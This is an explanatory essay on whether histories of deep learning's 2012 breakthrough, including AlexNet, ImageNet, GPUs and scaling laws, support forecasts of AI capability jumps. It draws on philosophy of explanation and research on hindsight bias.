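# Histories of AI progress as evidence for forecasts of capability jumps

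## How deep learning took off, and two opposite lessons drawn from it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from examples by adjusting networks with many layers of simple mathematical units. It became the leading approach to AI after 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto used it to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's mainstream AI systems are built with deep learning.

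People who forecast AI often argue from the history of that breakthrough. They usually rely on a retrospective account, an explanation by people who already know how a development turned out. The forecast is often about a capability jump, a gain in what AI systems can do that is well above what the earlier trend implied for that date. One forecaster might argue, for example, that a much larger training run will bring a sudden leap in ability because a much larger network brought one in 2012. Another might answer that enthusiasm for neural networks had already faded twice before 2012 and could fade again.

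### The basic ideas

A neural network consists of connected units, or "neurons", each of which computes an output from a weighted average of its inputs. The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses the example of recognising handwritten digits in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a November 2024 essay in the newsletter Understanding AI. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The weights on the connections, or parameters, are random at first. With each image, training strengthens the connections that push the network towards the right answer and weakens those that push it towards a wrong one.

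In a network with several layers, it is hard to tell which weights in the middle to change. Backpropagation is the standard solution. It starts at the last layer and computes a gradient for each weight there, which is an estimate of whether a larger weight would bring the output closer to the right answer. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradients for the layer before, and so on back to the first. Each round changes the weights only slightly, so a network may need millions of examples or more. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986, although others had found the basic idea earlier.

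Training of this kind needs a lot of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. An ordinary processor calculates one step at a time, while a graphics chip, or GPU, has hundreds of small units that calculate in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs for video games, but they also suit backpropagation, which splits easily into small pieces that can run at the same time. The chipmaker Nvidia opened its GPUs to non-graphics programs through a platform called CUDA.

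ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs. People also use the name for the yearly contest that used part of the collection. AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012, is named after its lead author, Alex Krizhevsky.

### The standard account of 2012

Neural networks already worked on small problems in the 1990s. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, built networks that read handwriting well enough for banks to use. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a commercial system that read several million cheques a day. The network in that paper had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. Neural networks did poorly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved to other methods, such as support vector machines, a mathematically elegant way of sorting examples into classes.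 Lee took an introductory AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 and came away thinking that neural networks were a backwater.

In the same building, Fei-Fei Li's group was putting ImageNet together. Li wanted a dataset with every kind of object that people commonly encounter, and ended up with 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. Li first planned to hire students to choose and label the pictures, but the group calculated that this would take more than 18 years, even with a streamlined process. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years, with three people looking at each image. Few colleagues thought the project was worthwhile. One mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and when the dataset came out in 2009, the conference gave it a poster rather than a talk.

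Li turned ImageNet into a contest to attract interest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The usual score, the top-5 error rate, is the share of images for which all five guesses are wrong. According to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Support vector machines won both times, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. But *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) records no entry in either year that used deep learning, the method that would later win.

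Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006, hoping scientists would use GPUs for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70 percent. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. In 2009 Hinton's group, one of the early users, trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia's GPUs, and Hinton told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy them. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused.

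Krizhevsky and a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, brought these strands together under Hinton's supervision. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported that their network, AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeCun's network of 1998. It trained for five to six days on two gaming cards. Lee sees few differences in design between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s, and attributes the gain to size. But the team did add several techniques, including a simpler type of neuron that sped up training several times over, and dropout, which switches off half the neurons in some layers at random to stop the network merely memorising its examples.

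AlexNet's error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The results page lists AlexNet's winning entry as using extra training images from the wider ImageNet collection. With only the images that every contestant had, the Toronto team scored 16.4%. The lead is about ten percentage points either way, compared with an improvement of 2.4 points the previous year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this still did not put AlexNet more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

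Li later said that three elements of modern AI had come together for the first time: neural networks, big data and GPU computing. Each was an enabling factor, necessary for the outcome to happen then but not sufficient by itself. In Lee's account, AlexNet would have failed without ImageNet and would have been impossible without CUDA. LeCun could not have trained a network of that size in the early 1990s because no chip was fast enough, and a supercomputer would not have helped without the pictures. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, agrees that each element needed the others and writes that by 2012 "the time was ripe".

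Neither CUDA nor ImageNet was made for neural networks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted a wider market for GPUs. Li wanted better computer vision by whatever method, and considered neural networks outdated until the results came in. So an observer in 2008 who followed only neural network research would have missed two of the three ingredients, and one who followed all three would have seen a shunned method, a dataset that few people wanted and a product that was losing Nvidia money. The combination did not surprise everyone, though. Hsu writes that Sutskever already believed that networks would improve with more data, saw an opportunity in ImageNet, and persuaded Krizhevsky to take on the project in 2011.

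### More scale, or a new idea?

Much of the AI industry has concluded from this history that size matters most and that increasing it will bring more breakthroughs. The idea goes back to the AlexNet paper, in which Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In a later edition, they reported that error rates had fallen by a further factor of three by 2015, although they credited "a host of technical advances" along with better hardware and more layers.

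The best-known general statement of this lesson is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. It argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the long run. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while and then stops helping. Meanwhile, the price of computation keeps falling, and simpler methods based on search and learning overtake the hand-built ones. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

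A year later the argument acquired numbers. A scaling law is a fitted formula that says how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. The textbook form, as given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts data it has not seen), C is compute, data or model size, L∞ is a floor below which the loss cannot go, and A and α are positive numbers fitted to experiments. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and found that simple curves of this type, with the floor set at zero, fitted them well, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were small. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. For compute α was about 0.05, so ten times the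 compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but noted that it must flatten eventually.

In a September 2024 blog post, OpenAI head Sam Altman drew on the history of deep learning to forecast its future. He wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts Intelligence Age will bring next leap*. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) summarized the post as a promise that scaling would continue to bring improvements. In a later post, *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that the gains are "continuous and predictable".

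However, a scaling law alone doesn't predict a capability jump, because the gains it describes are continuous and predictable. On a logarithmic curve, each equal step in ability requires multiplying resources by the same factor. To forecast a jump, a forecaster must also assume either that resources will rise abruptly or that some abilities will appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. The 2012 contest looks more like the first case, since the field went from no large networks to one large network between one year's contest and the next. That cannot happen again in the same way, because every leading company already trains very large models.

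Lee draws the opposite lesson, suggesting that the moral of AlexNet may be not to become too attached to conventional wisdom. In the years before 2012, most experts wrongly thought that neural networks were finished and that huge datasets were a waste of effort. By 2024 the consensus had reversed, and technology companies were leasing whole nuclear power plants to train larger models. Lee's forecast is therefore cautious. It allows for perhaps another generation or two of impressive results from scaling, but also "at least a chance" that progress from scaling will stall in the next few years, in which case the field would need a new set of stubborn nonconformists.

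Even Sutskever made a similar claim at about the same time, telling Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, had levelled off. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* points out that his new company had far less money than its rivals and so had an interest in that view.

Both lessons fit the 2012 result because scale was then the unorthodox bet, so its success supports betting on scale and betting against orthodoxy equally well. The lessons began to conflict only after scale became the orthodoxy, and the 2012 result gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Lee's version has the further weakness that one mistaken consensus justifies some doubt about the next but doesn't indicate when the next will fail, or in which direction. One reader replied under the essay that the conventional wisdom of the 2000s had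 been right, because the separate components did not work and only their combination did.

AI kept advancing after Lee wrote. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Lee's newsletter reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

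It is less clear that scale caused the progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in those figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

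This is weaker support for Lee than it appears, because OpenAI had not really tested scaling in those years. The one much larger model of the period, GPT-4.5, did have a better loss. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the "pause, not a halt" to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as evidence against a plateau. The measurements come from a small set of held-out data, though, and Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

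So both camps can cite part of the record since 2024, just as both can cite 2012. Citing AlexNet as evidence of more jumps assumes that quantity is again what is missing, while citing it as evidence of a coming stall assumes that today's consensus resembles the one of 2008. What would the history have to show to support either forecast?

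## Working out what a history claims: enabling factors, causes and inevitability

Histories of deep learning make claims of different strengths, and each supports a different kind of forecast. The weakest is that a factor was necessary, for example that AlexNet would not have won the 2012 ImageNet competition without GPUs. A stronger claim is that several factors were jointly sufficient, so that success followed once fast chips, a large labelled dataset and backpropagation were all available. Some writers go further and call the outcome inevitable, meaning that most plausible courses of events lead to it, with or without the Toronto team that built AlexNet. The strongest claim is that deep learning would have taken off at about the same time whoever had worked on it.

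A forecaster who knows only that a factor is necessary can say what will not happen without it. For example, someone who understood in 1995 how much compute a large network needs could have ruled out an AlexNet in 1996. If a set of factors was sufficient, a forecaster who sees the same combination again can expect the same result. A claim of inevitability supports the forecast that something will arrive eventually, but forecasting the year requires a claim about timing.

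These claims are partly independent. CUDA may have been necessary for a breakthrough in 2012 even if deep learning was inevitable, because deep learning might have arrived by another route a few years later. And if the factors came about by accident, they may have been sufficient for the outcome even though it was not inevitable.

Necessary factors are easy to mistake for sufficient ones, because a history of successes looks the same whether or not they are sufficient. Suppose, using invented counts, that two research fields have each run 100 projects, and that "the factors" are plenty of compute, plenty of data and a general learning method.

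| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Factors present, project succeeded | 9 | 9 |
| Factors present, project failed | 1 | 81 |
| Factors absent, project succeeded | 0 | 0 |
| Factors absent, project failed | 90 | 10 |
| Share of successes that had the factors | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Success rate of projects with the factors | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

In both fields every success had the factors, and a historian who interviewed only the nine winning teams would write the same history twice. But a new project with the factors has a 90% chance of success in Field A and a 10% chance in Field B, assuming it resembles the earlier ones. When every success had the factors, the arithmetic reduces to

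P(success given the factors) = P(success) / P(factors)

which is 0.09/0.10 in Field A and 0.09/0.90 in Field B. So the forecaster needs to know how common the factors were among all projects, including the ones that nobody remembers.

### Explaining and predicting

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether a good explanation of an event could also have predicted it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. In both, a conclusion follows from general laws and statements about particular conditions. For example, when someone puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. This follows from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the glass warms before the mercury does. The same reasoning is an explanation if given after the event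 and a prediction if given before it. They concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event beforehand.

Many everyday explanations fail this test. People say that a car turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. The standard account of 2012 similarly lists the conditions but gives no law for what happens whenever they occur together.

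The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations could not have been used to predict anything. His best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. Scriven argued that the earlier syphilis explains why a patient developed paresis, even though a doctor who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not. Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. The philosopher Philip Kitcher considers the case a continuing problem for Hempel's view, along with people's readiness to accept historical narratives as explanations when nobody can derive the outcome from general laws.

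Scriven and Hempel disagree about what "explain" means, but they agree that syphilis alone does not predict paresis, so a forecaster doesn't have to settle their dispute. A history can satisfy readers who want to know why deep learning took off and still give no reason to have expected it.

Another of Scriven's examples is closer to the way people talk about technology. A bridge collapses, and engineers blame metal fatigue after ruling out an excessive load and external damage. They may have had evidence of fatigue before, but only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it. Hempel answered that anyone who had known the full explanation in advance could have predicted the collapse. This preserves the principle but does little to help a forecaster, who has to know the explanation in advance. Saying that "the time was ripe" for deep learning in 2012 has the same problem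 if the main evidence of ripeness is that AlexNet won. A forecast based on ripeness needs a sign of it that is visible beforehand, such as the price of compute.

Hempel also distinguished the story of evolution from the theory of evolution. The story includes, for example, when dinosaurs appeared and when they died out, but it does not explain either event. The theory of mutation and natural selection partly explains such events, but accounting for the extinction also requires many facts about climate and competitors. A timeline of AI breakthroughs is likewise a story. A scaling law is closer to a theory, although it describes a regularity without explaining it.

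William Dray, a philosopher of history, argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians often explain how an event was possible. In one of his examples, a radio commentator reports that a baseball player has caught a ball that was about to hit a fence some twenty feet up. Listeners are baffled until they learn that the player had climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder explains how the player could reach the ball, but it does not show that he was bound to climb it or to make the catch. Much of the history of deep learning consists of explanations of this kind. For example, having two gaming cards explains how a student could train a network as large as AlexNet in under a week. Such an explanation helps rebut the claim that something cannot be done, but it does not show how likely anyone is to do it.

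Hempel treated explanations of how something was possible as pragmatic, meaning that they address what a particular questioner finds puzzling. Dray later asked whether one can completely explain an event without showing that it had to happen. Hempel thought so, provided that the explanation gives the event a suitable probability. By this standard, a historian must show that deep learning was reasonably likely, but not that it was inevitable.

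Explanations also often cover less than they appear to. One September, Sigmund Freud wrote "October 20th" on a page of notes, and he attributed the slip to a wish that a patient due on that date would come sooner. Hempel pointed out that the wish explains at most why Freud made some slip that expressed it, not why he made that particular one. Similarly, cheaper computing might explain why some learning method succeeded in the 2010s without explaining why a neural network won an image contest in 2012. An outcome is easier to call inevitable when it is described broadly, but a broad description gives less information about any particular event.

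In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific means, because we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. It follows that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. For example, anyone who could have described AlexNet in 2005 in enough detail to show that it would work would already have invented most of it.

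The usual reply is that one can predict that people will solve a problem, or roughly when, without knowing the solution. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. For example, a forecaster can use a scaling law to predict a model's loss before anyone trains it, without knowing what the model will learn. Popper's argument is stronger when a jump depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, because the forecaster then has no mechanism to reason from and can only look at how often such ideas have appeared before.

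In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Heather Douglas suggests a more practical view, in which explanations are tools that help people generate new predictions. She does not defend the claim that explanation and prediction have the same form. Her view gives a reasonable way to test a history of AI, by asking what new predictions it helps people make.

### Was deep learning bound to come?

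In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay he has since revised, the independent writer Gwern Branwen makes one of the strongest cases that it was. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms, given enough compute and varied enough experience. Gwern doubted this for years before changing his mind: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come."

His main historical evidence is a forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1998. Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough for AI long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough. From the falling price of computing, Moravec estimated that affordable machines would fall between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and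 rival a human in the 2020s. AlexNet, in 2012, ran on two graphics cards that listed at $500 each, in a computer that cost perhaps $1,500 to build.

Gwern also thinks that better ideas could not have sped up progress much. His 2018 review *ARPA and SCI* covers Strategic Computing, a programme through which the US defence research agency DARPA funded work on chips, parallel computers and AI from 1983 to 1993. The planners relied on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 per second, and the planners wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 per second. The faster hardware arrived, but the expert systems did not scale. Gwern argues that neural networks could not have taken their place, citing Hinton's view that computers at the time were thousands of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. He compares this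 to steam power, which Hero of Alexandria could use in an engine in antiquity, long before conditions allowed steam trains.

However, Strategic Computing is also an example of hardware arriving without success. Gwern says that AI in the 1980s lacked both the necessary computing power and methods that could have used it. Cheap compute was therefore not sufficient, and his conclusion also depends on the assumption that once compute is cheap enough for small groups to experiment freely, somebody will find a method that uses it well. That is plausible, because cheap experiments allow many failures. But deep learning is only one case, so its success in 2012 cannot show how reliably cheap compute leads to such methods. Moravec's price curve also covers only compute. AlexNet needed labelled photographs as well, which Li's group produced against the advice of colleagues.

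The timing also depended on people's willingness to pay. Gwern writes that GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that prompted his essay, "could have been done decades ago" with the world's computing resources and scientific budgets. If he is right, the date depended on the chips and also on who controlled the computers and what they believed. He quotes Sutskever as saying that after data and compute, the missing piece was conviction that the combination would work. In 2020 Gwern thought that Google's laboratories had the hardware, money and people to compete with OpenAI but did not believe in scaling.

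Moravec's forecast accounted for that lack of belief by assuming that AI researchers would be limited to cheap machines. The assumption held for AlexNet, but it no longer does. AI companies now build some of the world's largest computers for their own use, so the power of a $1,000 machine is a poor guide to when the next advance will come.

Historians have proposed other enabling factors. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking, the practice of comparing methods by their scores on shared tests, set the stage for the deep learning revolution. Each added factor makes the outcome look less inevitable. If five factors were all necessary, and each had an independent 80% chance of being in place by 2012, the chance of having all five was about 33%. A historian defending inevitability would have to show that the factors tended to arise together,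 or that something else could have replaced a missing one.

This also limits what we can learn by asking how the breakthrough might have come sooner. The forum post *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* asks what could have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier and finds it hard to name any single thing. That fits Gwern's account, but the breakthrough may still have been easy to delay. If it needed five factors, the lack of any one would have been enough to delay it, even though supplying one early would have achieved nothing without the other four.

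A research idea can fail because it lacks just one of the things it needs, often a suitable computer. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, calls this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

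Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Training them consists largely of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). Ordinary processors are bad at this because all the data has to pass through a single channel between the processor and its memory. Engineers built specialised parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of the working ones suited logic programming better than neural networks, and there was no consumer market to keep them in production. Video games eventually created a consumer market for one kind of parallel processor, the GPU. Hooker calls the result a "hardware fluke" and notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, while a year later other researchers solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

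The comparison shows how much GPUs helped, but it is also evidence that deep learning didn't depend entirely on them, because the Google team trained its network on 16,000 cores without any GPUs. A large company could use that many cores, but a student in Toronto could not have borrowed them. GPUs may therefore have been necessary for AlexNet but not for deep learning.

A path is contingent if small changes would have sent events along another route, while an outcome is contingent if small changes would have prevented it or long delayed it. It is easy to show that the path to AlexNet was contingent. Li might have taken her mentor's advice, or Sutskever might not have persuaded Krizhevsky to enter the contest. But another group might then have had a similar success with another dataset in 2014, and the difference would matter little to someone forecasting what AI can do.

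Hooker gives the example of Charles Babbage, who in 1837 designed a machine that could in theory be programmed to carry out any calculation. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts with enough precision, and when he died in 1871 there was no continuous path from his ideas to modern computers. Engineers rediscovered the stored program and conditional branching about a century after his design, once vacuum tubes had made such machines practical. Computers arrived even though nobody had carried on Babbage's work, but an investor in 1840 would have gained little from knowing that they would arrive eventually.

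Gwern and Hooker disagree less about why particular methods won than about whether other methods would have produced much the same results. Gwern suspects that older recurrent networks would probably have worked for language, and that the advantage of transformers, the design behind GPT-3, is mostly efficiency. Hooker could describe that as another win in the hardware lottery. But Gwern believes that other winners would have led to similar results, while Hooker thinks that the next breakthrough may need an entirely different combination of hardware, software and algorithm.

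Hooker's cases are good evidence that unsuitable hardware delays ideas, but weaker evidence that the field has lost an equally good alternative to deep learning. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One of the essay's examples, the capsule network, is an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. This does not show that it would have beaten standard networks on chips made for it.

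The hardware lottery supports some conditional forecasts. By Hooker's figures, a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to produce. It pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so chipmakers design for methods that already have customers. A forecaster can expect quick gains for methods that fit those chips and slow progress for the rest. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to language models, warning that hardware made for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

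Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would also create a market for those chips. Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks and announce them in advance, so the accident that helped AlexNet is a poor guide to how hardware will affect AI in the next decade.

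### A general rule from a few fields

Gwern and Hooker mostly explain how one approach came to succeed, whereas Sutton's Bitter Lesson generalises about many approaches. Sutton's essay is closer to what Hempel wanted from an explanation because its claim that breakthroughs eventually come from scaling up search and learning is something like a law.

Sutton's rule is about what happens "eventually", so a forecaster can't use it to predict how long researchers will take to find a good use for newly available computation. A chess computer based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Sutton writes that Go followed a similar pattern but took 20 years longer, even though computing became cheaper throughout that period. The Go programs also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves, which had not played a big role in the 1997 chess program. Sutton says that in these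 cases massive computation became available and researchers found a way to use it well.

In their essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise Sutton's choice of examples. They argue that chess, Go and tasks such as object recognition are narrow problems with clear right answers, and that Sutton's argument fails elsewhere. In car financing, for example, a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their model should predict. They also think the history has made researchers overconfident, because researchers were told for decades that neural networks could not do certain things, proved the sceptics wrong, and now dismiss new doubts as the same kind of scepticism.

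Later progress has weakened part of this criticism. One reader objected at the time that language as a whole is not a narrow field, and general-purpose language models have since taken deep learning far beyond board games and object recognition. The mathematical proofs of 2026 extend that record, although a proof, like a game of Go, has a clear standard of success. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about the more general point that a run of victories over sceptics does not show that the next sceptic is wrong, especially when the next doubt is about a different kind of problem.

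Sutton's examples are all fields in which scaling won, so they do not show how often it wins. Measuring that would require a list of fields chosen before anyone knew the results, including those in which compute grew and no breakthrough followed. But even those fields would not refute the rule, because it holds that scaling wins "eventually" and their breakthroughs may still be to come. The Bitter Lesson can reasonably guide a choice between a method that improves with more compute and one that does not, but it cannot show that a capability jump is due by a certain year.

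### Two arguments and their gaps

It helps to write out a forecast based on history as a list of premises, because the missing ones then become easier to see. The optimistic argument usually goes like this:

1. Compute, data and learning methods came together in 2012 and produced a jump.
2. Compute and data are still growing, and learning methods are still improving.
3. Therefore there will be more jumps.

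Both premises may be true, but the first describes factors being combined for the first time, in 2012, and the second describes later growth in factors that were already combined. The conclusion requires another premise, such as "whenever these factors grow by a large amount, a jump follows". A single success cannot establish that premise, just as nine successes could not distinguish Field A from Field B. Without it, the premises support a forecast of further progress, which may be quite smooth.

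A defender of the argument could reply that each new ability requires a certain amount of compute, so that steady growth will cross one threshold after another. This would close the gap if anyone could say beforehand where the thresholds were. Gwern, who is more confident about scaling than most writers, does not try. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he extends the scaling law to a model with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-3:

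loss of GPT-3 = 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73

loss of the larger model = 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24

The numbers 3,640 and 3,640,000 are training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer performs in a day at a quadrillion operations per second. Gwern asks himself what the larger model would be able to do and answers, "I don't know." He adds that he knows of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did.

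The argument also needs a premise about the future. Hempel noted that even an astronomer who predicts a planet's position must assume that no unexpected comet will hit it in the meantime. A forecaster who extrapolates from the growth of compute likewise assumes that nothing will interrupt the supply of chips, electricity and money during the forecast period.

The pessimistic argument starts from the accidents in the story:

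1. The breakthrough of 2012 depended on accidents, including a chip designed for video games and a dataset that few people wanted.
2. Nobody can forecast accidents.
3. Therefore nobody can forecast breakthroughs in AI.

The second premise is true of individual accidents but often false of large numbers of them. An insurer cannot say which houses will burn down next year, but can estimate how many. Forecasters can also estimate how often major breakthroughs will happen, but only roughly, because breakthroughs are much rarer than house fires.

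The argument also infers from accidents in the story of AlexNet that deep learning itself was a matter of luck. Those accidents show that this particular route was fragile. The conclusion also requires that few other routes led to a similar result, and the Google network of 2012 is some evidence that at least one other did. Even if only luck produced the last breakthrough, that would be no better reason to predict a long stall than to predict another jump.

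## Checking the account for hindsight and missing failures

The premises of both arguments come from people who already knew that deep learning had succeeded. That knowledge can make a breakthrough look more predictable than it was. It can also lead a historian to quote the few people who expected the breakthrough, to overlook similar projects that failed, and to treat teams that shared ideas as independent. A forecaster can check a history for these problems before relying on it.

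### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but the sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read something false.

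Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the reported outcome got a higher probability in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one class, students who believed the British had won rated this the most relevant of twelve facts, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it much less relevant. Similarly, someone who knows that AlexNet won may notice the growing power of GPUs and overlook the three years in which CUDA downloads fell.

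In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome. This barely helped, and knowing the outcome still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. A researcher's memory of having expected deep learning to succeed is therefore weak evidence unless something written at the time confirms it.

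Raising a probability after the event is sometimes reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge estimating the Gurkhas' chance of winning a war, who knows of four earlier wars just like it, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win again, their record is three out of five, and the judge can properly raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. In the same way, AlexNet's win is evidence that large neural networks work, but it is a mistake to think that people had this evidence in 2011.

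Later studies suggest the bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable, which they called small. Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between groups of equal size. Guilbault and colleagues also found a smaller effect for real events and case histories than for almanac questions about isolated facts.

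Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure's result is worded almost identically, so the two may not be separate evidence.

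It is also unclear how much hindsight bias harms later forecasts. Psychologists have long suspected that people who overestimate how predictable the past was become overconfident about the future, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier empirical evidence for this. A forecaster who exaggerates how foreseeable AlexNet was may or may not misjudge the next decade as a result.

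Timing may be especially hard to remember correctly. A review by Roese and Vohs (2012) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly estimated the probability of an outcome as events unfolded, and later tried to recall those estimates. They remembered the pattern of their estimates well but placed every rise in confidence too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the result is weak evidence about how people remember a decade of research. If it does apply, people will date the first clear signs of deep learning's success too early, and will expect too much warning of the next breakthrough.

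### Remedies, and the opposite mistake

Knowing about hindsight bias does not seem to protect people from it. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. According to Roese and Vohs, expertise helps mainly where people get clear and frequent feedback on their predictions, as weather forecasters do. Researchers who forecast AI breakthroughs get very little such feedback.

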